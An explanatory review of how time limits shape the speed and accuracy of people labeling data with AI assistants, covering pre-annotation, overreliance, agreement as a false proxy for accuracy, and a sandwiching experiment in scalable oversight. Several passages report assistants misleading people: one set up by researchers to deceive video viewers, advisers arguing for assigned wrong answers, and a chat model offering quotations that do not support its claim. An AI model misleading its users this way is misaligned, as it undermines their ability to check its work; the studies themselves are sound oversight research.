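# Time limits and the speed–accuracy trade-off in AI-assisted labeling

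## What does a time limit change for someone who labels with an AI assistant?

Labeling means answering a question about an item, such as whether a sentence in a chatbot's reply is true, whether a review praises the food or the service, or which of two summaries is better. Developers use these answers to train AI systems and to measure how well finished systems work. Labelers, the people who supply the answers, are also called annotators, raters, judges or evaluators.

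Most labelers have limited time for each item. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes a Guardian article in which a rater of Google's AI answers said her time limit was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Many labelers also have an AI assistant, and how much it helps them depends on the time limit. Assistance that helps a labeler who has one minute may make no difference to one who has six, and may mislead one who has twelve.

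### Three kinds of help

The simplest kind of assistant suggests an answer, which the labeler accepts, edits or rejects. Researchers call this pre-annotation. *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for marking which aspects of a product or service a reviewer likes or dislikes, offers such suggestions from a language model. A second kind finds evidence, such as a passage or a web page, and lets the labeler decide. A third writes a critique that points out possible errors in the output being judged.

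One system can do several of these things at once. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a fact-checking assistant that they built at Google DeepMind on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different groups of labelers different parts of this output. Labelers were slower with every version than without help, and slowest with the version that showed only search results.

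The kinds of AI help differ most when time is short, because only a suggested verdict is useful to a labeler who has no time to read. A labeler can accept a verdict in a second without checking it, but has to read a quotation and decide what follows from it. A critique also adds reading, though it may shorten the search for mistakes.

### Limits, pressure and budgets

A time limit caps the time for one item, after which the answer is submitted or the material disappears. Time pressure is the feeling of being rushed. A time budget is the total time for a set of items, which the labeler or the employer divides among them. Experiments often don't distinguish among the three, which makes their results look more comparable than they are.

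van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, borrow part of this distinction from the decision researchers Ordóñez and Benson, for whom a deadline creates pressure only if it makes people feel they must cope with too little time. Their own experiment contained all three things. They asked 109 final-year medical students and clinicians 16 clinical questions, first from memory and then with a search engine for medical articles, a plain form of located evidence. Each search had an enforced limit of three, six or nine minutes and a visible countdown. The limits added up to 96 minutes for everybody. After each question the participants also rated whether they had had enough time.

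The main comparison in the study groups answers by those ratings, not by the time limits. With the search engine, participants answered 41% of questions correctly when they reported high pressure and 65% when they reported low pressure. Question difficulty may explain part of this gap, because a person who cannot find the answer to a hard question will probably report having too little time, whatever the limit was. The answers from memory, given before any search limit applied, suggest this too, since they were somewhat less accurate on the high-pressure questions (31% against 36%). Some of the 24-point gap must come from the limit, but the grouping does not show how much.

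Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, came closer to isolating the feeling of time pressure. Their participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers. The others worked in blocks of the same length but saw no timers. Nothing happened to participants who overran the 60 seconds, so neither group had an enforced limit per puzzle. In the first experiment, participants without AI help averaged 63 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them.

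Jain and colleagues, by contrast, paid labelers by the hour and told them to put quality ahead of quantity. The labelers had no time limit on individual items and were presumably in little hurry. They lost nothing by reading everything the assistant found, which may be part of why all the help slowed them down. The operators of a platform with a 60-second cap could not expect the same behaviour.

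### The speed–accuracy curve

The idea that accuracy depends on time comes from psychology research on very fast decisions. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces it to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time and found that accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. A later explanation drew on Abraham Wald's statistical method for testing a batch of goods. An inspector draws items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence for or against the batch passes a threshold fixed in advance. A lower threshold means fewer draws and more mistakes. In 1960 Stone turned this into a model of human choice, the random walk, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. In this model, a person hurries by accepting less evidence before choosing.

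Plotted against time, accuracy stays at chance for a moment, climbs steeply and then levels off. Psychologists commonly fit a curve with three parameters, which *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, a study of sentence reading, sets out in full. With different letters, it is

d′(t) = A(1 − e^(−r(t − t₀))) for t later than t₀, and zero before,

where d′ measures how well a person tells right from wrong answers (zero is guessing), t₀ is the moment at which performance leaves chance, r is the rate of improvement and A is the ceiling. For a labeler, t₀ is roughly the time it takes to read the item. An assistant could act on any of the three. Located evidence might raise the rate, and a good critique might raise the ceiling by exposing errors that the labeler would never have found. A suggested answer does something stranger to the curve: a labeler who copies it at once is already as accurate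 as the assistant, so the curve no longer starts at chance.

In one experiment that Heitz describes, deadlines ran from 200 to 700 milliseconds and the evidence stayed on the screen throughout. Labelers read, search and change their minds over minutes, so the exact formula may well not hold for them. It is still worth using the general pattern, in which accuracy rises steeply at first and then flattens.

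Heitz also distinguishes between ways of making people hurry that labeling platforms tend to mix. Instructions to be quick are vague, and each person interprets them differently. Payoffs can penalize slow answers. People can plan for a deadline they know in advance, whereas a signal that arrives without warning forces them to answer with whatever they have worked out so far. In one comparison, the same people produced similar speed–accuracy curves under deadlines and signals, but were somewhat less accurate under signals. A countdown beside the item is a deadline in this sense, while material that vanishes unannounced is closer to a signal.

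Labelers who take longer are not necessarily more often right. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* distinguishes the effect of having more time from the effect of choosing to take it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing AI pre-annotations, reports practically no correlation between a labeler's time and accuracy (below 0.04). Each of those labelers could still become much more accurate when given more time. The correlation could miss this because slow labelers may be either careful or confused, and hard items take longer and still get labeled wrong. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent extra time on items with wrong suggestions but still did worse on them. An experimenter therefore has to set the time labelers get in order to measure how it affects their accuracy.

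### What help does to the curve

Assistance can improve on the unassisted speed–accuracy curve by raising accuracy at a given time or by letting the labeler reach a given accuracy sooner. The figures below are invented to show how both improvements can appear in one set of data.

| Minutes per item | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
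| 3 | 75% | 82% | +7 |
| 6 | 85% | 86% | +1 |
| 12 | 90% | 88% | −2 |

Under a one-minute limit, help adds ten percentage points of accuracy. To reach 82% accuracy, a labeler needs three minutes with help and about five without it (a straight line between the three-minute and six-minute figures gives 5.1). The two accuracy curves cross somewhere near eight minutes, and at twelve minutes help lowers accuracy. Three research teams could therefore test this same assistant at one, six and twelve minutes and correctly report that it helps a lot, makes little difference and does harm, respectively.

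Studies rarely measure the whole speed–accuracy curve. *AIANO* (2026) reports a test in which 15 people annotated material for information retrieval, once with an AI-assisted tool and once with Label Studio, an existing annotation program. With the AI-assisted tool, the median time per task fell from ten minutes to six, and F1, a score that combines how much of the marked material is right with how much of the right material gets marked, rose from 0.787 to 0.860. The tool as a whole was both faster and more accurate, though a more convenient interface may account for part of the gain. If it had been faster but less accurate, one measurement of speed and accuracy per tool would not have shown which tool was better. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions* gives that difficulty as the reason for measuring accuracy across a wide range of response times.

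### Reliance and overreliance

If an assistant makes a patient labeler worse, the usual explanation is overreliance. Reliance is how closely the labeler's final answer follows the assistant's. Overreliance is following the assistant's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

Researchers measure overreliance in ways that give quite different numbers. Swaroop and colleagues take the cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best and calculate the share in which the participant gave the same answer. Jain and colleagues test whether labelers do worse with the assistant than without it on the items that the assistant gets wrong. The second measure requires an unassisted group, but it excludes errors that labelers would have made anyway because the items are hard. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, unassisted labelers misjudged about 38%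 of the sentences that the assistant also got wrong. With only two possible verdicts, a mistaken labeler and a mistaken assistant nearly always agree, so the first measure would find heavy "overreliance" among people who had never seen the assistant.

The net effect of help depends on how often the assistant is right, how many errors its help removes in those cases, and how many, if any, it adds when the assistant is wrong. Jain and colleagues examined 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Showing labelers only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% where the assistant was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. When labelers also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% where the assistant was right but fell significantly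 below the unassisted group's where it was wrong, and the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

This could explain why the curves in the invented table cross. After one minute, an unassisted labeler makes many errors that a fairly good assistant can correct. After twelve minutes, few of those errors remain, but the labeler can still abandon a right answer for a persuasive wrong one from the assistant.

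### Time saved, excess errors and the price of a mistake

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes two measurements for any tool of this kind. Time saved is one minus the ratio of mean time with assistance to mean time without it. An escaped error is one still present when the worker has finished, and excess errors are the rate of escaped errors with assistance minus the rate without it. The person who checks both sets of answers should not know which had AI help. In *AnnoABSA*, suggestions cut the mean time per example from 34.8 seconds to 24.2, so the time saved was about 30%.

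A ratio of means describes the change in total hours, which can differ from the change for a typical task. Lijo reanalysed a study by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025. Across the same 246 tasks, the slowdown was 19% when calculated for the typical task and 24% when calculated for total hours. An employer with a time budget needs the figure for total hours.

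If a tool is faster and lets fewer errors through, there is no trade-off. If it is faster but lets more errors through, or slower but lets fewer through, the choice depends on how many minutes an escaped error takes to deal with later. Lijo leaves that estimate to the user and computes the break-even error cost, the value at which the decision flips, by dividing minutes saved per item by excess errors per item. Suppose the invented labeler takes six minutes per item without help and three with it, while errors rise from 15% to 18% of items. The break-even cost is 3 divided by 0.03, or 100 minutes per error, so the switch is worthwhile if an escaped error takes less than 100 minutes to deal with. Help that is slower but reduces errors is worthwhile only if an escaped error takes longer than the break-even figure.

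Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The 30% time saving was worthwhile only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

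Completion time alone can't show whether an AI assistant helped or the person neglected to check its work. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks it and finishes in 34 minutes, and the other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six. How long checking remains worthwhile depends on the assistant's error rate and on how much harm a missed error would do, and completion time measures neither. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that people who had to find information in long videos finished about 24% faster with an AI assistant than without one, even though the researchers had set up the assistant to deceive them. The time saving disappeared with short videos, possibly because some participants grew suspicious and went back to check.

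An accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether labelers improved because of the help they received or because they took more time. The labelers who saw search results and selected quotations gained six points, but they also spent longer on each sentence. The extra time probably doesn't explain their gain, because the labelers who saw search results without the quotations took the longest of all and were no more accurate than those who had no help.

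## Does assistance mainly save labelers time or make them more accurate?

Pre-annotation mostly saves time. In several experiments, labelers who corrected suggested labels took 20% to 40% less time than those who started from scratch, and quality usually changed little where researchers measured it. For some tasks, such as choosing themes for a short quotation, suggestions have saved no time. Gains in accuracy are rarer, and they are harder to establish because some research teams judged quality against a reference that the suggestions had influenced.

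### Producing a label and checking one

With pre-annotation, a labeler checks a label instead of producing it. Suppose it takes P seconds to produce a label from scratch, C seconds to check a suggested one, and a further R seconds to repair a suggestion. If the labeler changes a share w of the suggestions, the average time per item is C + wR, so the suggestions save time when

C + wR < P.

Assistance saves the most time when labels are slow to produce and quick to check, and few suggestions need changing. At worst, repair means deleting the suggestion and starting over, which takes as long as producing a label without assistance, so R equals P. In that case, a labeler who checks a suggestion in half the time it takes to produce a label has to keep more than half of the suggestions to save time. If checking takes 90% as long as producing, the labeler has to keep more than 90%.

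The variable w counts the suggestions the labeler changes, which may be fewer than the wrong ones. An error the labeler misses adds no repair time.

Marking up grammar comes close to the favourable case. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four labelers linked every word of a Czech text to the word it depends on and named the relation, choosing from 25 types. Each labeler did half the work from scratch and half by correcting the output of a parser, a program that proposes the whole structure. In an earlier test on similar text, the parser had got both the link and the relation right for about 91% of words. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long and was no more accurate, so the parser saved about 40% of the time.

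At 91% accuracy, a labeler has to correct about two words in a 20-word sentence instead of labeling all 20. Labeling time falls by a much smaller proportion, presumably because the labeler still has to work out the sentence's structure to find the two mistakes. Checking can take up nearly all the remaining time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds to extract the data from a published study. With human review, extraction took just under 14 minutes, compared with about 36 by hand.

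The 30% saving in *AnnoABSA* also comes from a task where each label takes several steps. Eight computer science students, all experienced in this kind of annotation, each labeled 50 restaurant-review sentences with suggestions and 50 without, on separate days. For every opinion in a sentence, they had to mark the thing being reviewed, mark the words that expressed the opinion, and pick a category and a polarity, but they could skip all of these steps when a suggestion was good.

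Suggestions can save time even when most of them need changing, if the corrections are quick. In a pilot reported in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 university volunteers marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style videos and said what each event was and whether it was normal. They left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabeled half, but on average they moved a segment's start or end by little more than a second. They averaged 146 seconds per video with suggestions and 190 without, a 23% reduction. The volunteers said the suggestions mainly spared them from deciding on an initial division of the video.

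Correcting a suggestion takes more work when the labeler has to reinterpret the item. In FrameNet annotation, a labeler decides which typical scene, such as buying or moving, each word calls to mind, then marks the participants in that scene. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) had five trained labelers review suggestions from LOME, a program built on a language model, for 311 sentences of Brazilian television news. The labelers accepted under 7% of the suggestions unchanged, deleted about 20% and edited most of the rest.

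The five labelers' average time per sentence fell from 15 minutes when working manually to 13 with suggestions. That small saving is doubtful. The suggestions saved no time on seven of the 12 news stories, and results for individual stories ranged from 16 minutes saved per sentence to 11 minutes lost. All five labelers also did the manual phase first, so they had more practice by the time they saw suggestions.

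### Why short choices gain little

Picking a label from a list takes only a click or two, so nearly all the work is reading the item and deciding which label fits. A labeler who checks a suggestion properly still has to do both. C is then about as large as P, and the only way to save much time is to skip the reading.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had predicted in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that suggestions would make labelers faster. They collected 7,000 annotations from 350 crowdworkers (410 in another version of the paper). The workers read excerpts averaging 592 characters from recorded community conversations and ticked the themes that applied. For conversations in New York about the pandemic, the list had 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

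Without help, workers took 54 seconds per New York excerpt. They took 78 seconds when a list of GPT-4's suggestions appeared below the text, and 66 when the interface had already highlighted the suggested themes. Only the assisted groups had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which probably explains some of the extra time. Even if that question took 12 seconds, the highlighted version would only have matched the unassisted time. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as workers who saw none.

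Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match short messages from phone customers with one of 21 purposes. One group saw all 21 in alphabetical order. Two other groups saw the five that a small model ranked as most probable, and had to click to see the rest. The average time per message was 9.36 seconds without assistance, 8.81 seconds with the weaker of two models (6% less) and 9.07 seconds with the stronger (3% less).

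With the weaker model, workers took 6.45 seconds per message when they found the label they wanted among the five suggestions. When they opened the full list, they took 14.65 seconds, far longer than the unassisted group, perhaps because the list was now sorted by the model's ranking instead of alphabetically. They opened it for 29% of messages, and at those speeds assistance would have stopped saving time at about 35%. Workers with the stronger model opened the list less often (17%) but lost more time when they did, and their break-even point was about 19%. These break-even figures are rough because the messages for which workers opened the full list were probably harder to begin with.

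*AnnoABSA* cites an apparent exception, a study that found a 73% saving in labeling propaganda in tweets, which are short and call for judgement. The labels may have been laborious to enter, or the labelers may have checked the suggestions lightly.

The table shows the time saved alongside each team's measure of quality. It includes *AIANO*, the tool for annotating documents and questions, for comparison. A negative time saving means labelers were slower with help.

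| Study | Task and number of labelers | Time saved | Quality without help → with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikulová and colleagues | Grammatical structure (4) | about 40% | Words with the right link and relation: 94.5% → 95.0% |
| *AIANO* | Finding documents and answering questions (15) | 40% (medians) | F1 for finding documents: 0.79 → 0.86 |
| *AnnoABSA* | Opinions in restaurant reviews (8) | 30% | Not measured |
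| Gutiérrez and colleagues | Events in video (18) | 23% | Agreement with a consensus: 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Belcavello and colleagues | Scenes and participants in news (5) | 13% | Required participants marked: 95.8% → 90.7% |
| Desmond and colleagues | Purpose of customer messages (54) | 3% to 6% | Correct labels: 72% → 78% or 79% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Themes in conversations (350) | −22% to −45% (GPT-4, New York) | No independent measure |

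### Where accuracy rose

The gain on the customer messages is the most trustworthy in the table, because experts had labeled the messages before any worker saw a suggestion. Assisted workers were right six or seven percentage points more often, although only the difference for the weaker model was statistically reliable. The models helped by narrowing the choice, since the right label was among the weaker model's top five for 86% of the messages and the stronger model's for 94%. Their first choices were right for only 44% and 59%, compared with 72% for unassisted workers, so copying them would have lowered accuracy.

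The stronger model did not make workers any more accurate. When its first choice was wrong, workers picked it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the weaker model. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's confident mistakes made workers wary. The stronger model's remaining mistakes may also have been on ambiguous messages that workers would have misread the same way on their own.

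The gain in *AIANO* may not have come from the language model at all. Participants used the model to write answers from passages they had already highlighted, but nobody scored those answers. The F1 score measured whether participants had highlighted something in the right documents. They had to search for those documents, and *AIANO* offered full-text search while the rival program did not.

Assistance can't improve accuracy on tasks that people already do perfectly without it. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a randomized trial in which people extracted data from papers on emerging infectious diseases. They got every item right, with or without a language model. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

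Showing labelers where to look, instead of what to answer, may improve both speed and accuracy. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct the boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. For one group, the boxes' edges were colored from blue to red according to the model's uncertainty about their position. That group took 24.8 seconds per image, compared with 26.7 for the others, and its boxes overlapped slightly better with a reference that the researchers had redrawn (89.0% against 88.3%, with the model's own boxes at 86.9%).

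With the colours, people focused their effort where the model was least certain, whereas without them they tended to adjust boxes that already fitted and leave the doubtful ones alone. The colours made no detectable difference on easy images. Boxes improved most on images of medium difficulty, and labelers saved nearly three seconds on the hardest images. The evidence for an overall time saving is weak, since the result is statistically significant in a one-sided test but not in a stricter two-sided one.

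Suggestions can also change what gets labeled, which a single accuracy score wouldn't show. In the FrameNet experiment, the number of annotated words and phrases rose by 24%, from 129 to 160 per news story. Most of the increase seems to come from sentences that had no annotation in the manual version. One story went from three annotated sentences to 20, while the number of different scenes per annotated sentence hardly changed across the whole sample. Labelers marked 96% of the participants that the FrameNet rules require when working by hand, but 91% when correcting the output of LOME, which had marked only 34%. They apparently left a few of LOME's omissions uncorrected. The experiment doesn't show whether the annotations were correct, because Belcavello and colleagues regard several readings of a sentence as legitimate and used no answer key.

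### When agreement passes for accuracy

Where there is no answer key, researchers often measure agreement instead, either among labelers or between a model and a majority of labelers. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when labelers see the same suggestions. Two people who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree on 74.5% of the items. If both start copying an assistant that is right 80% of the time, they agree on every item, but their accuracy falls to 80%. The assistant would then get a perfect score against an answer key made from their labels.

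When workers labeled the New York excerpts without assistance, their majority vote included only 40% of the conversation themes that GPT-4 suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, it included 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of majority votes as an answer key for GPT-4. GPT-4's labels were the same each time, but its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' votes and 0.79 against the votes of workers who had seen its suggestions in a list.

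The change would also have misled someone studying the conversations. The theme that people based their vaccination decisions on data appeared in four of the 200 excerpts when workers labeled unaided and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. Someone with 20 themes to consider will overlook some, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. Agreement would rise whether workers noticed themes they would otherwise have missed or simply deferred to GPT-4. To find out which happened, someone has to compare the labels without knowing where they came from.

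In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five trained students annotate the grammar of 360 English sentences to make three answer keys. For the first key, one student annotated each sentence by hand and another corrected the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of two different parsers. Both parsers scored 82% against the handmade key, but each scored higher against the key made from its own output (89% for one and 88% for the other).

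Each parser also scored two or three points higher against the other parser's key than against the handmade one, because the two parsers shared some tendencies. Language models may well show the same effect. In the experiment with conversation themes, GPT-4 and Llama, a model from Meta, agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with unassisted people. A key made with one model's suggestions would then inflate the other's score as well.

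The student who had not worked on a sentence judged the disagreements between its keys without knowing which key was which. For links between words, the students preferred the handmade key to the parser-based ones in 64% and 61% of cases. Where a student had approved a link that only one of the parsers proposed, they preferred the handmade version nearly 80% of the time. So part of the extra agreement was on parser errors that people had let through. The comparison somewhat favours the handmade key, though, because two people had worked on each of its sentences and only one on each sentence in the others.

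In the Czech experiment, labelers' agreement about relations rose from 0.96 to 0.99 with the parser's help, on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, while accuracy stayed level. That accuracy figure deserves more trust than most because, for every sentence, two of the four labelers had never seen the parser's output, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled the disagreements. A better parser may also explain why quality held up in this experiment but not in the English one.

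The video pilot had a weaker reference. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with a consensus of all six people who had labeled the same video, with or without suggestions, so the consensus included that person's own work. They rightly treat the result as a diagnostic rather than the truth, since an unchanged score of 0.64 can't show that accuracy held steady. Their breakdown of the disagreement is more informative. With suggestions, people agreed more closely on when an event ended (a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds instead of 2.1), but the variety of labels they gave to events barely changed. Most users of such data would probably welcome the closer agreement on end times and would want to know about any change in the variety of labels.

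A larger claim from medicine calls for similar caution. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) report that 13 clinical trial coordinators extracted information from trial protocols more accurately and at least 40% faster with an AI system. The researchers work for the company that built the system. A language model also determined part of the answer key, with people reviewing the cases where its confidence was low and a random sample of the rest. Only the accuracy result depends on that key.

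### Who sets the pace

None of the experiments in the table capped the time for a single item. Desmond and colleagues came closest by allowing half an hour for 100 customer messages, or 18 seconds per message. Workers used about nine seconds, so the limit is unlikely to have rushed them. Schroeder and colleagues recommended 20 to 30 minutes for a batch of about 20 excerpts, and workers took 35 minutes on average. The Czech labelers spent from 50 to 280 minutes on the same amount of text.

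Labelers who set their own pace can use assistance to finish sooner, get more labels right or make less effort, and incentives probably influence which they choose. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a flat fee plus two cents for every correct label, and they benefited mostly in accuracy. Participants in *AIANO* were unpaid. They finished sooner and found the work easier, with mental demand falling from 35 to 15 on a standard workload questionnaire. *AnnoABSA* measured only the students' time, so any change in how carefully they worked went unrecorded.

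A time limit on each item would change these results, even if the labelers and suggestions stayed the same. Suppose the Czech labelers had to submit each sentence after 60% of the time they needed to annotate it from scratch. On average, they would just finish if they were correcting the parser's output, but they would leave about 40% of the words blank if they annotated from scratch at their usual speed. The experiment would then have shown a large gain in accuracy and no time saved.

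## Can a chat assistant make up for too little reading time?

A chat assistant can make up for too little reading time to a large extent if the answer is somewhere in the text. In a 2022 experiment, readers had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30, and a chat assistant restored about four fifths of the accuracy they lost to the time limit. They found it most reliable to ask the assistant for quotations and look them up in the story. In later tests, people who lacked knowledge instead of time did no better with an assistant than they would have by copying its answers. Current models are also too good at reading comprehension for the original experiment to work as it did then.

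### Sandwiching

Research on scalable oversight asks how people can supervise AI systems that are better at a task than they are. This is hard to study directly, because someone has to know the right answers to tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both sound medicine and nonsense.

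Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the idea, trying a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their labelers could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts.

A sandwiching experiment needs labelers who can't do the task alone. Researchers can recruit people who lack the necessary knowledge, but then they need specialists to write or check the answer key. They can instead give capable readers too little time. Any fluent reader can answer a question about a story after reading it properly, so a trustworthy answer key is easy to produce, but the same reader may be unable to answer it after only five minutes with the story. Researchers can also adjust how weak the labelers are by changing the time limit.

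### Stories that people cannot skim

The timed questions came from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts. Three quarters of the texts are fiction, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Bowman's team put the length of a story at about 5,000 words. A typical text is probably nearer 4,000, because the average of 5,159 that Pang's team gives includes punctuation marks.

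Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase. They paid writers to read each text in full and gave them bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong. Five people tested each question under a time limit. They read the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text before it disappeared, and five more seconds to answer. A question counted as hard if most of these five got it wrong but untimed readers agreed on the answer. Almost exactly half of the questions were hard. A majority vote of three untimed readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

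The untimed readers also rated how much of the text each question required. They chose "at least a third" only 26% of the time for hard questions and 22% for the others. These ratings varied widely between readers, but they suggest that readers spend most of their time finding the right part of the story, which an assistant that has the whole text can help with.

### The five-minute experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten labelers through the data-labeling company Surge AI. Five worked on QuALITY and five on MMLU, a set of high-school to professional-level exam questions. Each labeler answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation.

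For QuALITY, the story appeared at the top of the chat. Five minutes after the labeler opened the task, the system submitted whichever answer the labeler had selected and closed the conversation. Labelers were instructed not to read the story from start to finish and warned that the assistant alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right. The MMLU group had no time limit.

Labelers saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference here, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Any practice effect would also have favoured the unassisted questions, which came last.

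The scores below leave out one labeler from each group.

| | QuALITY (five minutes) | MMLU (no limit) |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler, no help (average) | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Weighted vote of four, no help | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| One labeler with the assistant (average) | 76.8% | 75.4% |
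| Weighted vote of four with the assistant | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Experts | 93.5% (untimed readers) | 90.0% (an estimate) |

The weighted vote gave more weight to labelers who were more confident. Because there were only 100 questions, the 86.0% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

The fairest measure of how much the assistant helped compares group votes. A vote of untimed readers got 93.5% right, and a vote of hurried readers without the assistant got 50.0%. The time limit therefore lowered accuracy by 43.5 points, and the assistant restored 36 of those points.

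That recovery took 20 minutes of labor per question, from four labelers working five minutes each. For many of the stories, one person could read the whole text in that time. Reading also takes much less time per question when several questions are about the same text. The untimed readers who checked QuALITY read a text and answered 20 questions about it, along with some follow-up questions, in 50 to 60 minutes, or at most three minutes per question. Five minutes was too short in the experiment because questions came one at a time, usually about a different story. An employer who can group questions by document may not need the assistant.

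### Asking for quotations

In the labelers' notes on what worked, one wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant a question and then ask for a quotation that contained the answer. The labeler could then search the story for the quoted words, which takes seconds. Even when the assistant paraphrased, its answer usually contained something to search for, such as a planet or a "radium gun". Once labelers had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, asking, for example, why a character missed a party instead of whether he was there.

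This worked less well for questions of interpretation. When labelers asked about a story's message, the assistant was more likely to invent things or read too much into a weak hint.

A labeler can use a search to confirm that a quotation is real, but still has to read it to see whether it supports the answer. In one conversation that Bowman's team published, the labeler asked what a space captain had lost by spending a night at a pleasure palace. The assistant replied that a pirate had escaped, and supported this with two paragraphs about a letter and a dancer that never mention a pirate. The labeler then asked one by one about details in the answer options, such as whether the captain was mugged, had a girlfriend or went into rehab, and chose correctly.

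A real quotation can also mislead by what it leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Bowman's assistant made mistakes but wasn't instructed to mislead anyone, so the labelers had an easier task than they would have had with an assistant that was trying to persuade them.

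### How much of the gain came from the clock?

Individual labelers gained 28 points from the assistant on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. The ten-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the time limit, because the labelers and the kinds of questions also differed, and the MMLU labelers started from a higher score. On QuALITY the assistant had the source text, whereas on MMLU it relied on what it had learned in training. The time limit did apparently change how people worked. QuALITY conversations averaged 6.3 turns, compared with 10.9 on MMLU, and QuALITY labelers hardly ever restarted the assistant to see whether it would contradict itself, a common tactic on MMLU.

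To measure the effect of time alone, researchers would have to give people the same stories under several time limits, with and without the assistant. Bowman's experiment tested both conditions, but only with a five-minute limit. The readers who checked QuALITY provide an approximate score for unlimited time without help, but there is no score for unlimited time with help. A vote of untimed readers reaches 93.5%, so an assistant could add at most 6.5 points for a group like that, and its value must shrink a great deal as the limit is relaxed. It is unknown whether the benefit disappears after ten minutes or after 30, or whether a fallible assistant would talk careful readers out of correct answers.

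The two experiments also suggest that accuracy without help may barely improve between 45 seconds and five minutes, then climb once people have time to read the story. People in the 45-second test earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten questions, so they got about half right. Bowman's labelers had more than six times as long and, without help, also got about half right. This comparison is rough because the groups had different pay and questions, and one question in ten in the speed test was an attention check that was probably easier than the rest. If accuracy does follow this pattern, the smooth curve that psychologists fit to fast decisions would miss the late rise, and an assistant would be most valuable before that rise begins.

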